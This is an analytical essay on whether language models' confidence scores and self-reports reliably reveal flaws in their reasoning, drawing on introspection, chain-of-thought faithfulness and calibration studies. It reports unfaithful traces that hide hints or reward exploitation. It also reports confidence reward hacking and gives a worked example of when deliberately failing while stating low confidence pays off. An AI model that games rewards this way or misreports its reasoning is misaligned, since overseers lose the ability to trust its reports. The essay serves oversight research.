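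Researchers often answer this objection by having people check a sample of the labels. Such checks can show that the labels are usually right, but when flags are rare, raw agreement can be high even if the labels miss many flaws. If humans flag 10% of steps, a check of 50 random steps would contain only about five flagged ones, too few to estimate the miss rate well. Human checks also can't rule out difficulty, position or fluency as explanations for the agreement, because these affect human flags too.

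A spot check is more useful if raters judge a random sample of steps without seeing the labels or the confidence scores. Researchers can then use it to correct the main result:

corrected agreement = agreement with model labels on all steps + (agreement with humans − agreement with model labels, both on the checked steps)

Suppose a score agrees with the model labels on 90% of 10,000 steps. On 200 steps checked by humans, it agrees with the model labels 91% of the time and with the human labels 84% of the time. The corrected agreement is 90 + (84 − 91) = 83%. This formula works because raw agreement is a simple average; kappa and AUROC need a more elaborate correction. The uncertainty comes mainly from the 200 checked steps, so adding more model labels would barely reduce it.

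## What does agreement show about trusting a model's self-reports?

Agreement between confidence scores and human flags can look like a reason to rely on what a model reports about its own reasoning. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's confidence scores are low where people flag steps.
2. So the scores track soundness.
3. So the model can assess its own reasoning.
4. So people can trust its reports where nobody checks.

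The evidence of agreement is weak for self-reports, since P(true) mostly ranked steps about as well as guessing. Even if a future model's stated confidence closely matched human flags, each later claim would still need further evidence.

### Flaws that neither side notices

The flags can show whether reasoning is sound only if they mark most of the real flaws and the agreement between the model and the raters isn't due to something else, such as the problem's difficulty. The model and the raters also mustn't share blind spots, and their agreement can't test whether they do.

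Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals two surveys both missed, and it shows the problem well. Suppose raters find 60 real flaws, low scores find 40, and 30 of these are the same. The raters caught 30 of the 40 flaws that the scores found, or 75%. If they caught 75% of all flaws, there are 80:

estimated flaws = found by raters × found by scores / found by both = 60 × 40 / 30 = 80

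Together, the raters and the scores found 70 flaws out of an estimated 80, so about 10 remain. If there were also 20 fluent, plausible flaws that neither could detect, all three counts and the estimate would stay the same, but the true total would be 100. The method assumes that a flaw found one way is no more likely to be found the other way, and shared blind spots break that assumption.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer direct evidence that expressed confidence tracks how sound the reasoning is. The study used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces from 15 small models, including whether the certainty in each trace matched the strength of its reasoning. Among text-only models, 96% of sound traces were labelled as matching, compared with 3% of traces that reached a right answer through wrong reasoning.

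However, GPT-4o was given the correct answer and judged both how sound the reasoning was and whether the model's confidence matched that soundness. If a model nearly always sounds sure, any trace that GPT-4o rates as weak counts as overconfident, and any trace it rates as strong counts as well calibrated. The calibration label could then be little more than GPT-4o's rating of the reasoning.

Plain expressions of doubt avoid this circularity. Text-only models were right 14 percentage points less often when their traces contained them. Nyandwi and colleagues also compared repeated attempts at the same mathematics problems, using two versions of one model. Within the same problem, the gap was 9 points for one version and disappeared for the other, which had been trained to reason at length. For the reasoning version, at least, doubt seems to have reflected how hard the question was rather than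 how good the attempt was.

### Reading the text or looking inside

"The model can assess its own reasoning" could mean that the model can reread a trace and spot mistakes, as any competent reader might. It could also mean that the model has information about its reasoning that no outside reader has. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel directly but other people have to infer from your face or what you say.

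Agreement with human flags can't show whether a model's confidence scores reflect its own reasoning process or only the text it wrote. Human raters see only the text, so a model whose scores match theirs may be judging only the text too. A better test is to give a second model the same text and see whether its scores match the human flags just as closely.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this test to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Four models wrote sentences at low and high temperatures and judged which setting had produced each one. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the models were no more accurate about their own sentences than the other models were, and their reports followed the style of the sentence rather than the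 actual setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for grammar, where models' stated judgements of sentences matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models.

Privileged access may exist only for some subjects. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's hidden states after it had read the question, and others used a different model's hidden states. Over full test sets, a model's own states gave little or no advantage. The three main models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so signs of difficulty in one were good predictors of difficulty for the others.

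Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states now predicted its success about 5% better than the outside classifier did on factual questions, but still no better in mathematics. The 5% doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, because this selection puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage: anything it has learned from the other model's success now leads it to wrong predictions. But the same disadvantage produced no gap in mathematics, so the difference between the subjects is probably real.

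That contrast makes sense because whether a model remembers a fact depends on the model, while the soundness of a calculation can be checked on the page. A model can judge its own arithmetic well without privileged access. But if it has no such access, its judgement of a step deserves no more trust than that of an equally capable model that didn't write the step.

Stated confidence has an internal source, at least for short answers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They replaced the model's internal state at the line break after a high-confidence answer with the state from the same position after a low-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The internal state at that position also explained much of the variation in stated confidence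 that token probabilities couldn't.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't simply make up a number when asked. It is weaker evidence that the model has access to how it produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues put the finished answer into the prompt and found that changing the internal state just before the answer began had no effect on confidence. The model seems to evaluate how well an answer fits a question, and it could presumably do the same with somebody else's answer. The main experiments also suppressed chain of thought, so they don't show how a model forms its confidence in a long argument.

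The strongest positive results on introspection come from experiments that change a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- It is accurate.
- It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- The model didn't infer it from its own earlier output.
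- The model represented the fact about its own state internally before or while reporting it.

A model that rereads the notebook trace and correctly doubts step 4 fails the third condition, because anyone could draw the same conclusion from the text. Lindsey tried to rule this out by recording the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding it to the model's activity during an unrelated exchange. When asked whether it detected an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1, both now old models, did this about 20% of the time when the injection had the right strength and location. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and says he didn't directly demonstrate the fourth condition.

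Another of his experiments is more relevant to self-assessment. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response, and the model's later answer described the word as an accident. When they also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activity, its answer described the word as intended. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own text from supplied text, but Opus 4.1 evidently had some internal way to do so.

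A signal inside a model may barely affect its answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an open model with 32 billion parameters was asked whether an injection had happened. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% when one had and 0.2% when none had, so it would have answered "no" almost every time in both cases. Better prompting greatly improved detection. When a model's self-reports agree poorly with human flags, the model may therefore still have an internal sign of the flaw that the question didn't bring out.

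None of these experiments concerns flaws in reasoning. A model that detects an injected concept might still be unable to detect that it misread a question.

### How a step reads and what it does

People who check a trace usually want to find the steps that decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals which steps those are. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance of reaching the answer that the model eventually gave:

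importance of a step = chance of that answer with the step − chance without it

They estimated each chance by having the model continue the trace 50 times from that point. Suppose that in the notebook trace, 30% of continuations from the end of step 3 reach $20.80, and 98% of those from the end of step 4 do. Step 4 then has an importance of 0.68. Step 5, which rater B flagged, can add at most 0.02. Step 3 is sound but might add nothing, because the model would have computed the same total in nearly every continuation anyway.

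In one real trace, two steps read almost identically, both beginning "Alternatively, maybe" and suggesting there might be an error. The first had no effect on the answer, but the second led the model to a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

On mathematics problems, only 1.8% of the reasoning steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, clearly changed the chance of its answer by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked four models to find these steps from the text, then trained versions of the same models for the task. They scored both the original and trained versions by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing scores about 0.02. A perfect judge couldn't reach 1 because each step's measured importance is an estimate, so they also calculated a realistic upper limit.

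| | Responses with a wrong answer | Responses with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judges | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Upper limit | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best untrained judge scored only about a ninth of the limit. The trained judges did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but this may partly reflect a shortcut. Small models often produce a wrong answer suddenly in their last step, so a judge can do fairly well by picking that step. On responses that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% of the judges' most confident picks (the top 0.5% of steps) were correct.

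The judges in this study were all language models, and they rated importance rather than soundness, so the study can't show how well people would do. It also contains no confidence scores. It does show that a step's wording can be a poor guide to its effect. If this is also true for human readers, a confidence score could agree with their flags and still lead them mostly to faults that made no difference.

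Du and colleagues point out that a calculation can be essential to a proof and still score zero for importance, because the model would have made it in every continuation. Their measure shows where a trace could have gone differently, which is only part of what a reader might mean by importance.

They also tried the method on moral judgements about everyday conflicts. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the model's responses had at least one step that clearly moved it towards its answer, compared with only 15% when the prompt did. The model still wrote out its reasoning after a suggestion, but the suggestion had usually determined its answer before the first step.

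### Does the trace disclose what drove the answer?

A model's account of its reasoning must also be faithful to be relied on, and people can't establish that by flagging unsound steps. In the terms of *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), some of the prompt's influence on the answer can bypass the reasoning trace, however plausible the trace looks.

In the usual test, researchers plant a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a widely cited version in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

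Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. A hint in the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Traces acknowledged the hint least often when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before (35.5%) and most often when it was an answer key obtained without permission (79.4%).

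These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% for the same traces. For hints that quoted a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. No person labelled the traces to check which method was more accurate. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints. The ranking of models within one study is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

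People who see only the final answer miss most of this information. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so there was little reason to discuss the hint in a short reply.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it does include. They took traces that failed the hint test and applied other tests, such as replacing the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the failed traces passed another test, so their content did affect the answer. They also found that a model may mention the hint on another attempt. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a close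 to 0.9 chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts.

The objection is right that an omission isn't a false statement. It gives little comfort to someone reading a single trace, though. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89

A figure near 0.9 can therefore occur even when seven out of eight traces don't reveal the hint. Extra attempts barely helped when the hints were metadata or marked options.

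A more favourable result comes from asking whether explanations help people or models predict what the explainer will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

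gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 78% is a gain of 0.08 / 0.30 = 27%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access.

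A simpler explanation is that each model has its own stable views, such as how much age matters in heart disease, and expresses them whenever it explains an answer. Knowing those views would help an observer predict the model's behaviour without any access to how it reached a particular answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own responses. The models improved, even on prompts from a source not used in training, but the paper doesn't claim that the improvement comes from introspection or privileged access.

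Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 answered that a car should continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it answered that the car should swerve. The first explanation has no unsound step for a rater to flag, and only the answer to the second question shows that it is false.

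A model can also give arguments that look sound for a conclusion its reasoning did not determine. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction in the internal states of Qwen2.5-14B that corresponds to approving or agreeing. Pushing the model along this direction could change its verdict, and its reasoning changed to fit. On a question about toads and frogs, a push towards "no" produced an argument from their differences, while a push towards "yes" produced one from their biological classification. Strong pushes also produced plain falsehoods, such as that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet. Because the intervention was artificial, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

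### When training rewards confidence

A confidence score that helps identify flawed steps today may stop doing so if developers train the model on it. Before such training, a drop in token probability at a flawed step is a by-product of how the model writes. If training rewards high confidence, the model can increase its reward by correcting the step or by writing the same flawed step with more certainty. In the notebook trace, the second option would raise step 4's score from 0.90 to 0.97 and leave the discount wrong.

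*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that rewards based on a model's own certainty or its majority answer eventually collapse, whatever the settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole text, without normalising for length, favoured very short responses. Rewarding low average entropy led the model to pad its responses with repeated text, much like the repetition that gave Phi-4-reasoning's traces high confidence. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also warns that optimising confidence can increasingly weaken its link to correctness.

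Rewarding accurate confidence is safer, but the details matter. Suppose a model states a confidence c and receives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. On a question that it would get right 60% of the time, an honest 0.6 earns an average of −0.24. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. A bonus b for right answers changes the average for an honest attempt to

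bp − p(1 − p)

where p is the chance of being right. This is above 0 only if b is greater than 1 − p. With a bonus of 0.3, the model still gains by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 70%. With a bonus of 1, it never does.

Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They found that it can arise selectively in practical datasets when the reward allows it, and that rewards designed to prevent it are effective. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained first on correct answers and then on its confidence alone. The confidence reward rose while the responses got shorter, and in one case the model's output was a confidence of 0.003 and a request for more context instead of an answer. The paper's remedy is to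 train on both goals together.

If a model failed on purpose and reported low confidence, its scores would agree very well with human flags even though its reasoning had got worse. Rising agreement during training is therefore not enough to show that reasoning has improved. The repetition and deliberate failures in these studies make it plausible that training on confidence would make the scores worse at locating flaws. This is still an inference, because the studies measured answers and rewards, not flags on individual steps.

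### Using scores to direct review

A confidence score can help people find flaws even if it doesn't truthfully report anything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are flawed, and low confidence marks 60 of the flawed steps and 180 of the sound ones. Then 25% of the marked steps are flawed, compared with 10% of all steps.

| | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Not marked | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |

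A reviewer who reads the 240 marked steps can find up to 60 flaws. Reading 240 steps at random would turn up about 24, so finding 60 would take about 600 steps. Although kappa is only 0.25, the score saves more than half of the reading, whether or not the model represents the flaws internally.

The same figures show why a lack of marks isn't a guarantee. If errors are independent, the chance that ten unmarked steps are all sound is

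(720 / 760)¹⁰ = 0.58

So about four in ten such sequences would contain at least one flaw. Errors usually cluster, which would lower that share somewhat. If the 760 unmarked steps formed 76 sequences of ten and all 40 missed flaws fell in ten of them, 87% of the sequences would have no flaws, but the scores would not show which ten did.

These figures change on harder work even if the score detects flaws equally well. In the next table, the detection rate stays at 60% and the false-alarm rate at 20%, and only how common flaws are changes.

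| Share of all steps flawed | Marked steps flawed | Unmarked steps flawed | Ten unmarked steps all sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 25% | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 0.02 |

Someone who tested the score on easy problems and then trusted unmarked steps on hard ones could be badly wrong. The detection rate would probably change too, because models make different mistakes on harder problems.

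Reviewers can guard against this by also reading a random sample of the unmarked steps. In the original example, a sample of 100 would contain about five flaws, which would show that the score was missing many. The sample has to come from the work in question, and the reviewers have to be able to judge it. On problems beyond their ability, they can't measure how many flaws the score misses, and they can't infer it from earlier agreement on easier problems.
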